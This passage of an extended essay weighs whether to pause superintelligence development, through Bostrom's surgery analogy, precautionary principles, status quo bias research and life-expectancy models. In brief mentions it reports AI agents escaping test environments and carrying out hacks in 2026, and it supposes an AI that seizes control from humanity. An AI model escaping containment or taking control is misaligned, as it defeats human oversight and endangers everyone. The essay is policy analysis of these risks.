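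Bostrom adds that if anyone can say that building superintelligence would kill everyone, one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". But in the second claim, "everyone dies" means that everyone now alive would eventually die, as everyone alive in 1800 has, not that humanity would go extinct. Bostrom knows this, and he explicitly adopts a person-affecting view, on which the survival of the species doesn't matter in itself. Anyone who thinks it does will find the two claims much less alike.

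Still, he is right that people are not safe without AI. But an unsafe baseline isn't enough to turn Russian roulette into surgery. Imagine a revolver with a bullet in one chamber and, in the other five, darts containing a drug that cures heart disease. Someone fires it at a sleeping man who would otherwise soon die of heart failure. The shot gives him a five in six chance of a cure, and a surgeon might offer him worse odds. Firing the revolver is still an outrage because nobody woke him to ask for his consent.

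Bostrom adds that the right decision depends partly on how much risk the patient will tolerate and how much she values later years of life. She can decide both for herself, but a few AI executives would decide them for everyone.

An ordinary bypass operation also can't kill bystanders. Suppose a new kind required an anaesthetic gas that had a one in ten chance of escaping through the ventilation and killing everyone in the building. No decent hospital would allow it, however much the patient wanted it or stood to benefit.

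Bostrom could reply that everyone is a patient and no one is a bystander, because everyone is mortal. But a five-year-old girl will probably live for about eighty more years. No surgeon would offer her a dangerous operation now to prevent a heart attack in 2100, especially if surgery was improving. Bostrom himself recognises that groups differ over when to launch superintelligence. He thinks that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable. So his single patient stands for billions of people with different prognoses, who would all have to have the same operation on the same date.

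The surgery analogy is a much better argument against a permanent ban than against every pause. A patient may sensibly postpone surgery while doctors develop a safer method, and Bostrom makes the same point about waiting for safety research. His calculations usually favour short delays, and he suggests moving quickly until such AI exists and then being ready to pause before full deployment.

### Reasons for a default

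A default can be justified without being neutral. Courts presume that defendants are innocent, which favours defendants, and there are good reasons for it.

The best reason for making developers wait comes from people's entitlements. Sunstein's argument that law created the status quo is convincing for property and company charters, but much less so for people's bodies. Hosein thinks it very plausible that rights against bodily harm exist regardless of what any government decides. Killing people would still be wrong, for example, if a parliament repealed its murder laws.

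Nobody can bargain these rights away on another person's behalf. Hosein imagines promising your iPod to Zaida in exchange for theatre tickets. She gets no right to the iPod, because it wasn't his to give. Similarly, someone who takes a job as Bob's bodyguard doesn't gain permission to break a stranger's leg to save Bob. An AI company can promise patients that its engineers will work on a cure, but it can't promise to risk their neighbours' lives to find one, because those lives don't belong to the company.

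This gives a default against proceeding only when AI is dangerous enough to infringe those rights. If AI is no riskier than a toaster, developers may carry on, and the same concern for entitlements protects a patient who wants to accept their help.

Another defence of waiting is that nobody knows what superintelligence would do, whereas people have plenty of experience of living without it. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, so natural dangers probably don't carry a high risk of extinction in any given decade.

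Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, is less reassured by this record. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, and he argues that intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to the species that has it. He thinks even a well-aligned AI would inherit this problem. He doesn't call for an end to AI research, but he thinks uncertainty about the value of general intelligence imposes a duty of caution, partly for the sake of any new beings developers create.

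His comparison isn't very persuasive. Horseshoe crabs have survived, but countless other species without general intelligence have died out. Most people also want more from life than a horseshoe crab gets. Even without the comparison, though, we can see that intelligence has been useful to humans mainly because humans were the ones who had it, so its past usefulness doesn't guarantee that building something more intelligent would benefit us.

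Bostrom points out a weakness in the appeal to ignorance. The danger without superintelligence may not stay the same, because other powerful technologies are on the way. A world with engineered viruses and no advanced AI to help defend against them would also be new. A preference for familiar dangers could also be status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one.

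### Who has to prove what

The *precautionary principle* is the usual way to turn caution into a rule. As Druzin and colleagues define it, when significant harm is possible and delay may have irreversible consequences, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction.

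In this form the principle is a reply to people who want to wait for proof that AI is dangerous. It doesn't show that governments must pause AI, since testing or licensing might be enough to satisfy it. It could also support the case against a pause. The old man with the failing heart has a right to life too, his death would be irreversible, and he could say that a lack of certainty about AI's medical benefits is no reason to postpone the work that might save him.

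*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on those who create potential risks and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Developers would have to prove that their AI was safe before building it. Sunstein objects that this version "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. It therefore forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

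A pause carries many risks that the principle would forbid. Bostrom warns that work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, and that enforcement might require a powerful apparatus of control. Computer hardware could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends. If a government had to prove that none of this would happen, it could never impose a pause. The principle therefore leads to a deadlock similar to the one created by giving everybody a veto.

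One could try to rescue the principle by applying it only to new dangers. Developers would have to answer for the danger of their AI, and the government for the danger of its enforcement, but nobody would have to answer for heart disease. This makes the principle usable and fits the idea that people are especially responsible for the dangers they create. But it does this by ignoring deaths from long-standing dangers, and the old man could reasonably ask why his death should count for less because people have been dying of heart failure for centuries.

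Sunstein's alternative, in *Laws of Fear*, is a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for only the most serious risks. He also grants, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, that it makes sense to spend resources on preventing even a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism. Extinction would be a complete disaster, so the narrower principle can favour a pause when AI threatens extinction and the pause only delays some benefits. But if the pause itself makes a catastrophe more likely, for example by prolonging the danger of a war that advanced AI would have prevented, one would have to compare the two risks of catastrophe.

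It may be more useful to treat a burden of proof as a choice about which mistake to make more often. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

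The same arithmetic works for AI. Let *p* be the chance that proceeding causes a catastrophe that a pause would have prevented. Let *L* be the loss from wrongly proceeding and *D* the loss from wrongly pausing. On expected losses alone, a pause is better when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/(*L* + *D*).

If wrongly proceeding were 20 times as bad as wrongly pausing, the threshold for pausing would be 1/21, or about 4.8%. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% would justify a pause that removed at least half the risk, while an estimate of 0.38% wouldn't justify a pause even if it eliminated the risk. The ratio of 20 is invented, and people who disagree about AI would choose very different ones. But a legislature that sets a burden of proof chooses a ratio, even if it doesn't state one.

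Developers would also need a way to meet the burden of proof. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing advanced AI once it met safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that precise enough standards would be hard to write. In one of his models, he assumes that safety tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. If real tests were no better, a developer might never be able to show that its risk was below 4.8%, even if it was, and the burden of proof would then amount to a ban.

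## Is preferring the present state of affairs a bias?

Someone who wants AI developers to wait may have weighed the dangers carefully, or may just be used to a world without superintelligence. Likewise, someone who wants them to carry on may just be used to seeing a new model every few months. Either preference is status quo bias if it rests only on familiarity. Psychologists and economists have plenty of evidence that people favour what they already have, but it is much harder to show that they are wrong to do so.

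### The great-uncle's money

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. One question asked them to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choosing whether to invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students read that all four were new options. Others read that the great-uncle had already invested much of the money in one of them, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Municipal bonds were chosen by 32% of students who saw four new options, 47% of those told the money was already in the bonds, and 21% of those told it was in something else.

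The groups were small, but the same pattern appeared in most of the questions. Pooling the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that when an option was presented as the status quo, the percentage of students who chose it was about 17 points plus 0.83 times the percentage who chose it under neutral wording. So if half the students would choose an option under neutral wording, about 59% would choose it as the status quo.

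Suppose a government asked people whether AI development should continue as now or pause, and 55% chose to continue. If the formula held for that question, only about 46% would have chosen it under neutral wording. In the third year of a pause, the same effect would favour keeping the pause. This is only an illustration, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser don't claim their results explain real votes.

They did find a similar pattern in real decisions about health insurance at Harvard. Among employees aged 42 to 51, about 23% of those who had recently joined a plan chose the long-established one, compared with 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980. Only about 3% of employees switched plans in a typical year. Some who stayed may have had a good reason, such as a doctor they had known for years.

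Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two groups of Americans, of 311 and 316 people. They found good support for the effect in the questions about a road safety budget, the inheritance and a choice of academic jobs, but little or none in the question about the colour of a new car. One explanation they suggest is that changing the colour costs nothing and has a certain result, whereas people considering a new job may imagine costs and uncertainties that the question left out. If so, part of the effect may come from a sensible habit of keeping what one has when changing is usually costly. They couldn't test this with their data, but they recommend caution about claims that the bias is pervasive.

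These experiments show that calling an option the status quo changes how many people choose it, but not which people chose badly. A student who keeps the bonds out of inertia might still have the best investment of the four. Similarly, if we learned that many people oppose superintelligence partly out of habit, we would have a reason to treat their opposition as weaker evidence, but we would have learned nothing about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

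### A vaccine that sometimes kills

Keeping things as they are usually means doing nothing, so a preference for the status quo is easy to confuse with a preference for inaction. Psychologists call the second preference *omission bias* when it leads people to favour a harmful omission over a less harmful act.

*Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) asked people to make decisions about an imaginary child. In one experiment, a flu epidemic would kill 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Someone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. Most people demanded a much safer vaccine. The reluctant ones would tolerate about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, and some would tolerate none. People were even more reluctant when they read that the vaccine endangered a particular group of children whom no test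 could identify, although the overall risk was the same.

In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov later varied the status quo separately from whether the person acted. People always thought an act that led to the worse outcome was worse than an omission that did, and most of the experiments showed an overall preference for omissions. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues looked for omission bias in parents' real decisions. They sent 200 surveys to subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and found the bias there too, though these readers may not be typical parents.

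Replications provide less evidence for omission bias than for status quo bias. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records a successful one from 2020, in which 313 participants judged harm through action more immoral than harm through inaction. But that study repeated a 1991 experiment on moral judgement, not the vaccine experiment. Another team found no sign that omission bias affected how people perceived or remembered information about vaccines, according to The Communication Initiative's *No Evidence that Omission and Confirmation Biases Affect the Perception and Recall*. That result concerns perception and memory, so omission bias could still affect people's choices. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccine studies show a preference for omissions at all, and whether such a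 preference would be a bias.

Each side in the AI dispute can compare its policy to the vaccine. A supporter of a pause sees AI as the epidemic, and would liken the reluctant parent to a legislature that refuses to act because some patients would die waiting. For Bostrom, the epidemic is ageing and disease, and the reluctant parents are people who refuse to build superintelligence because it might kill them.

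Ritov and Baron's question is an imperfect comparison for AI policy because the same child faces both the flu and the vaccine. She has every reason to want the smaller risk, and it is hard to see whom a parent would protect by refusing the vaccine. AI policy would often reduce one person's risk by increasing another's. The five-year-old girl, for example, would gain little from the cure that the old man with the failing heart is waiting for. Someone who refuses to endanger her for his sake may simply believe that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. That belief could be mistaken, but a survey about vaccines can't show that it is.

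### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, wanted a way to detect status quo bias in moral arguments, where no experimenter can swap the labels. Their main example was a safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Many people think its consequences would be bad. The test has four steps:

1. Pick out the quantity that the proposal would change, in this case intelligence.
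2. If you think moving it one way would be bad, consider moving it the other way.
3. If you think that would be bad too, explain why neither change could improve on the present level.
4. If you can't, you have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Suppose a hotel guest finds the heating where the last guest left it and says that making the room any warmer or cooler would make it worse. He could be right, but it would be a coincidence, because most settings could be improved by a small change in one direction or the other. He therefore needs to explain why this setting is an exception.

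Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer the present level. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might do no good, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people as they are. Other people pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test because they don't favour the present level. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, objects to parents choosing their children's genes, and he also seems to think that parents already control their children too much.

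Bostrom and Ord don't discuss AI in that paper, so these applications are only illustrations. We can ask someone who says that slowing AI progress by a tenth would be bad whether speeding it up by a tenth would be good. Andreessen, who considers any slowdown a form of murder, would presumably say yes and pass the test. Many other opponents of a pause would hesitate, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research. Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present pace is best.

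That would be difficult. The pace depends on how much investors will spend, how many chips factories can make and how hard the companies compete. Nobody chose it because it suited humanity, and if Russell is right, even the chief executives who set it would rather stop. She could reply that competition tends to find the right speed. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar argument, that evolution would already have found the best level of human intelligence. They answer that evolution favours reproduction, which isn't the same as a good life. Competition likewise favours companies that win customers and investment, whether or not that keeps everyone safe.

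A supporter of a pause passes this version of the test easily, because she thinks slower is better. The test is harder for her if it is about the capability of AI instead of the speed of its development. She thinks more capable AI would be bad. If she doesn't also think it would be good to go back to the AI of 2022, it is suspicious that the best level of capability is the one developers had reached when she began to worry.

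Her best answer is that she would stop at today's level because she can't tell where going further becomes dangerous, not because she thinks this level is the best. She is like a man crossing a frozen lake in fog who stops because the ice has held so far and he can't tell where it gets thin. This seems a good reason to stay where he is, but it depends on the ice having held. After the escapes and hacks by AI agents in 2026, someone who gives this answer may have to consider going back to less capable AI.

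The test also works less well for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. A person who opposes both halting AI development and doubling its pace may believe only that the best pace is somewhere in between, not that today's pace is exactly right. That wouldn't be much of a coincidence. To be consistent, though, she should be open to a modest change in one direction or the other.

Supporters of a pause may also be biased toward the present state of affairs. Bostrom and Ord apply their test for this bias to a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried about much longer lives but said it wouldn't want shorter ones. Suppose someone regards the deaths of patients during a pause as sad but tolerable because people have always died of heart disease. If she would call a new disease that killed the same number of people an emergency, she is probably giving the deaths during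 a pause less weight because she is used to them.

### The flooded mine

People can resist the first test by saying that any change would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord designed the *double reversal test* partly to meet this reply. In their story, a poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the poison starts to disappear. Everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the poisoning, unless somebody deliberately prevents it, for example by pouring in more poison.

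It would be absurd to lower people's intelligence to its original level once the poison has gone. But by refusing to do so, people accept the higher intelligence they would have rejected at the beginning. If that higher intelligence is good after the poison has gone, there is at least a strong initial case for the treatment in a world that was never poisoned. The story works by setting two baselines against each other, the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody interferes.

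In a similar story about AI, a flood closes the mine that supplies most of the very pure quartz needed to make advanced chips. Nobody is hurt, but advanced AI will now arrive five years later than expected. Someone who thinks faster and slower progress would both be bad would presumably want the government to pay for a factory that makes artificial quartz, to keep AI on schedule. Five years after the flood, the mine reopens. With both sources running, chips are more plentiful than they would have been without the flood, and AI is set to advance faster than it did before.

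If she says the government should keep the factory open, she has accepted faster progress, and it is hard to see why she wouldn't have supported the factory before the flood. If she says the government should close it, she is consistent, but she still has to explain what is so good about the original pace.

Other people wouldn't want the factory at all, and some might be quietly relieved by the flood. They don't think a five-year delay is bad on balance, so if they oppose a five-year pause, it must be for some other reason. They may object to sending engineers to prison, or to a state that stops one person from helping another. These are respectable objections, and Bostrom and Ord say that their tests can't fully address them because the tests deal with consequences. The flood example separates the loss of five years from the fact that someone imposed it, since a patient who dies waiting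 has a complaint only if somebody made her wait.

Suppose instead that a researcher discovers a trick that halves the cost of training, so that advanced AI will arrive years early. The same woman would presumably want to limit the size of training runs to keep progress at its old pace. Later the trick stops working on newer chips, and the limit now holds progress below its old pace. If she would keep the limit anyway, she has a reason to support one today.

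If she would keep the factory in one story and the limit in the other, the two tests give her reasons both to speed AI up and to slow it down. The obvious explanation is that she is attached to whatever is already in place. She can't tell from the tests which answer to give up.

### Reasons to stay put

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can have good reasons for resisting change in both directions, such as the cost of the transition. The United States might sensibly keep its old weights and measures even if the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. A pause would also be expensive, since data centres would stand idle, teams would break up, and developers would have to rebuild some of what they had lost once it ended. That expense could justify opposing a pause of a few months that achieved little, but it is a weak objection to one that removed a serious risk of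 AI killing everyone.

Uncertainty is another reason to prefer the status quo, though a more limited one than people tend to assume. Bostrom and Ord point out that a change may turn out better than expected as well as worse. They imagine a tribe of our distant ancestors debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, unable to foresee literature or music. So uncertainty favours the status quo only if the bad surprises outweigh the good ones in expectation. With superintelligence they may well do so, because people can usually end a delay that has gone on too long but can't reverse extinction. The deaths of patients during the delay are also irreversible, however.

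The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a quite different reason in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that we have reason to keep particular valuable things that already exist, even if destroying one would let us replace it with something somewhat more valuable. A town can refuse to demolish its medieval church for a slightly finer one because it values that particular church, without misjudging the architecture. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention a small German town that had to move because of a mine. The residents could choose from scores of plans and picked one very like the winding layout of their old town. They may have been trying to keep what they could of a place they loved, although their choice looks like status quo bias to an economist.

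Cohen's view is a good reply to anyone who would welcome happier and cleverer machines replacing humanity. Humanity exists and is valuable, so we have reason to keep it even if its successors would be better. The view also supports a pause more than it supports proceeding, because hardly anyone cherishes a rate of technological progress the way people can cherish a church or a way of life.

Cohen's argument for conserving existing value doesn't settle the matter, because the old man with the failing heart is also a particular valuable thing that exists. If superintelligence would save him, conserving existing value is a reason to build it. Cohen defended keeping what is valuable, so his argument gives no reason to preserve heart disease.

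In "Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value" (2015), Jacob Nebel argued that preferring something because it is the status quo can be fully rational, partly because it can be rational to favour valuable things that already exist. If he is right, a person could fail the reversal test without making an error. This is plausible for choices about one's own life, such as keeping an old house simply because it is one's own. It is less plausible as a reason for imposing something on other people. Someone may rationally prefer the world as it is, but a dying stranger could fairly ask why he should wait for a cure because of that preference.

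### A pause without the bias

The main argument for a pause is that developers are exposing people to a risk of death without those people's consent. This argument passes the reversal test because more risk would be worse and less would be better, so it doesn't depend on today's level of risk being special. The patients' argument also passes, since more deaths from disease would be worse and fewer would be better.

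A supporter of a pause has to give up any tendency to give less weight to deaths from familiar causes, and any dislike of superintelligence based only on its being new. An opponent has to give up the idea that the present pace of AI is natural and needs no defence. Both concessions matter, but most of the case for a pause still holds if the risk is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate of over 10%. If LeCun is right that there is almost no risk, little of the case holds, and many of the people who still wanted a pause would probably be biased.

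A permanent ban is harder to defend than a temporary pause. Being unable to judge the risks of more advanced AI is a good reason to wait, but if we become able to measure them, we will need a different reason to keep waiting. Someone who wants AI to stay at its present level forever would have to say now what that reason will be.

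## How much does each course cost the people now alive?

Comparing a pause with proceeding also requires a rough estimate of how many years of life people would lose under each. Bostrom tries to estimate this in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, counting only people who already exist and only how long and how well they live. He writes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. Within those limits, he often finds that existing people would do better to accept a very large risk than to wait long.

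### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so someone who stayed at that level of risk would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

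Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people an average of 1,400 × (1 − *x*) more years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or equivalently *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence raised the number of years people could expect to live from 40 to only 60, instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

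The general formula also allows for a better or worse life. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and let *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching is then better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

With risks of 1/40 and 1/1,400 and equal quality of life, the limit is again 97%. Doubling the quality of life after the launch raises it only to 98.6%. But if people gained only 20 years, the same doubling would raise the limit from 33% to 67%.

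The 97% figure, like the surgery analogy, is an argument against a permanent ban. It has little bearing on a pause, because it applies only to people who will never have a safer chance.

The figure also covers only the risk that everyone dies. Bostrom points out that superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive, so the acceptable chance of building such a system could be even higher, perhaps 100%. That would follow only if the survivors got the long lives he hopes for. An AI that had permanently taken control from humanity might instead keep people alive only for its own purposes.

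### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, but some of them die during the wait. If the fraction is a tenth, a 50% risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from the launch by more than the expected loss from dying before it. That loss is roughly a person's chance of dying that year, which is 2.5% in the model, multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well, because someone whom the launch would have killed loses little by dying first. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting then removes about two percentage points of risk, the loss is also about two points (2.5% × 80%), and the best delay is only about eight months. If the risk is 50%, the first year removes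 five points, the loss is little more than one, and the best delay is 9.4 years. If the risk is 5%, the best choice is to launch immediately.

The exact formula for the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk at the start and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for a tenth a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting isn't worthwhile. Very fast progress makes the best delay short because the job is soon done, and very slow progress makes it short because waiting achieves so little. For example, a 50% risk that halves every year justifies waiting 3.9 years, but one that falls by only 1% a year doesn't justify waiting at all.

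Bostrom then adds three complications. In the table, each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| What the model includes | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years |
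| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Aversion to risk | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as this year. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18, so the 97% limit falls to about 44%. The 97% limit therefore depends on people caring as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about next year. Some people might, but discounting isn't obviously irrational.

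Risk aversion matters because, as Bostrom notes, few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. He models this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. A life of *x* years has a value proportional to *x*<sup>1 − γ</sup>, with γ = 0.26 taken from research in health economics. Someone with that γ would refuse the coin toss for double their remaining years, but would accept it for slightly more than two and a half times those years. Even with the highest γ he tries, 0.35, they would accept it for three times those years. Plenty of people would surely refuse that too, and for them the best delay would be longer than the table shows.

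Launching can still be very dangerous even after the best delay. In the last row of the table, people who start with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year should launch after 8.4 years, when there is still about a one in five chance that the launch will kill everyone.

### When to wait

Safety research may go faster once there is a superintelligence to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers are five years away from building one, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, after which progress slows again. People should pause for 3.6 months after building the system if the risk today is 20%, and for 1.3 years if it is 50%. If they could also choose how fast to build it, then at a 20% risk they should build it immediately and wait 1.3 years before launching it.

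This would be a good reason to save a pause for later, but it assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen. Researchers would have to study a superintelligence for months while keeping it contained. We can't assume they would manage this, because much weaker AI agents escaped from their test environments in 2026.

Waiting would also do much less harm to people now alive if death rates were lower. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years, because a person's risk of dying in those 50 years would be lower than their risk over ten years today. A government that wanted a long pause would therefore have a strong reason to fund ageing research heavily and to let scientists use existing AI for it.

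### Sixty-two million deaths a year

One can check the tradeoff without any of these models. About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths at once, a one-year pause would result in 62 million deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation, so the pause saves lives on balance only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.75 points.

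If the risk is 10%, Hubinger's minimum, the pause would have to remove about a thirteenth of it to save as many lives as it lost. It seems reasonable to hope that a year of serious safety work would do that, though nobody has shown that it would. If the risk is 0.38%, as in the large forecasting study, even a pause that removed all of it would lose more lives than it saved.

If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the pause would lead to about 6 million deaths and would have to cut the risk by only 0.075 percentage points to offset them. Even if the risk were 0.38%, removing a fifth of it would be enough. A five-year pause would have to cut the risk by about 3.8 points if AI would have prevented every death, and by about 0.38 points if it would have prevented a tenth.

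New medicines take years to test and distribute, but this affects who would die because of a pause more than how many. Suppose AI would end deaths from disease ten years after its launch. If the launch is a year late, those deaths also end a year late, and the people who die of disease in that extra year die because of the pause.

The calculation also treats every death as an equal loss. If AI medicine gave each person it saved ten more years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the required cut would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.19. If medicine could give everyone 1,400 years, a person who died during the pause would lose as much as anyone else, and the required cut would again be 0.75 points.

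Bostrom's model also makes a short pause look much more harmful than it would be, because it overstates how many people would die during it. He gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year so that they live 40 more years on average. Real people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon and much more likely to die near the end of that time. Only about 0.75% of people now die each year, so at the start of a pause, people in the model die at more than three times the real rate.

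The assumed death rate can determine whether people should launch now or pause for several years. Suppose the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year. With yearly deaths at 2.5%, people should launch immediately. With deaths at 0.75%, they should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%, which takes four or five years. The lower rate is a rough correction, since the people alive today will die faster as they age.

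### Priority to the worse off

So far this section has counted a year of life equally, whoever gets it. On a *prioritarian* view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues, without giving figures, that this favours an earlier launch. People who are poor or ill have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and those who are old or very sick may not live to see a safer one. He notes that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations.

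The result depends on who counts as worse off. Some people think that about 70 years make a full life, and that dying later than that is not much of a misfortune. On that view the young have priority because a disastrous launch might stop them from reaching 70, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that extra years seem worth little only because old age now brings so much illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently didn't feel that their lives were already full.

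He is probably right about the old, but his argument about the poor assumes they would share the gains, and he sets aside most questions about who would get what. The farmer in Malawi would bear the full risk of extinction from the day of launch. If the new treatments took twenty years to reach his village and he died before then, an early launch would have exposed him to that risk without any medical benefit. Priority to the worse off would then be a reason to wait until the launch was safer or someone had arranged for him to be treated.

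### How much is there to gain?

Nobody knows whether superintelligence could stop people from ageing, but the limit stays high even if the chance is small. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60. The average is then 194 years, and the limit falls only from 97% to 79%. The 1,400-year outcome, which is the hardest to check, accounts for 140 of those 194 years.

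Discounting makes the result depend less on that possibility. If each future year counts for 3% less than the one before, the same 10% chance of 1,400 years gives a limit of about 19%, much lower than 97%. That is still above Hubinger's minimum, so even a sceptic about very long lives might prefer launching today to a permanent ban.

The case for proceeding is much stronger if AI will save lives than if it will mostly make people richer. "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, studies how long a utilitarian planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra benefits lose their value. A family with a comfortable house would gain something from a second one, but they would be foolish to risk their lives for it. When Jones assumes that AI also reduces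 mortality, the planner can accept much more risk.

Häggström objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being and gives little weight to their other preferences. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want a later AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. Häggström replies that he also cares about future generations, whom the calculation leaves out. No opposing wish cancels this concern, because people who don't exist yet can't want an earlier launch for the sake of people now alive.

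Someone could answer that people are confused about what they want, and that on reflection they would agree with the calculation. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject the kind that offers people much longer lives along with a 95% chance that everyone dies. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, because in his simplest model, launching at that level of risk is best only if safety research is making no progress at all. When he discounts future years by 3%, it is best never to launch in that situation. Still, people aren't mistaken about what they want just because they care about something other than their own life expectancy.

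### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom suggests in a footnote that one could treat the risk of extinction more generally as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A 10% chance that everyone dies would then count the same as the certainty that one person in ten dies. Existing people lose the same number of years in expectation in both cases, but in the second, more than seven billion people survive to have children and continue what earlier generations began. Anyone who cares even slightly about what happens after they die has a reason to think the first case is worse.

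Counting future people makes a pause much easier to justify. If another 100 billion people will live provided humanity survives, extinction means the loss of about 108 billion lives instead of 8.2 billion. A one-year pause that leads to 62 million deaths then needs to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.06 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.75.

If the future contains more people, the reduction in risk needed to justify a pause falls almost to zero. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom himself estimated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That is more than die in a year, so this reduction would justify a one-year pause even if everyone who died that year would have lived without the pause. Many people will find this absurd, and it has the usual problem of multiplying a tiny probability by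 an enormous number. But much less extreme assumptions also lead to a different answer from the 2026 paper's.

Future people are also at risk from dangers other than AI, so even on this view waiting is risky. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those continuing dangers against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept an even higher risk, which he thought rather worrying.

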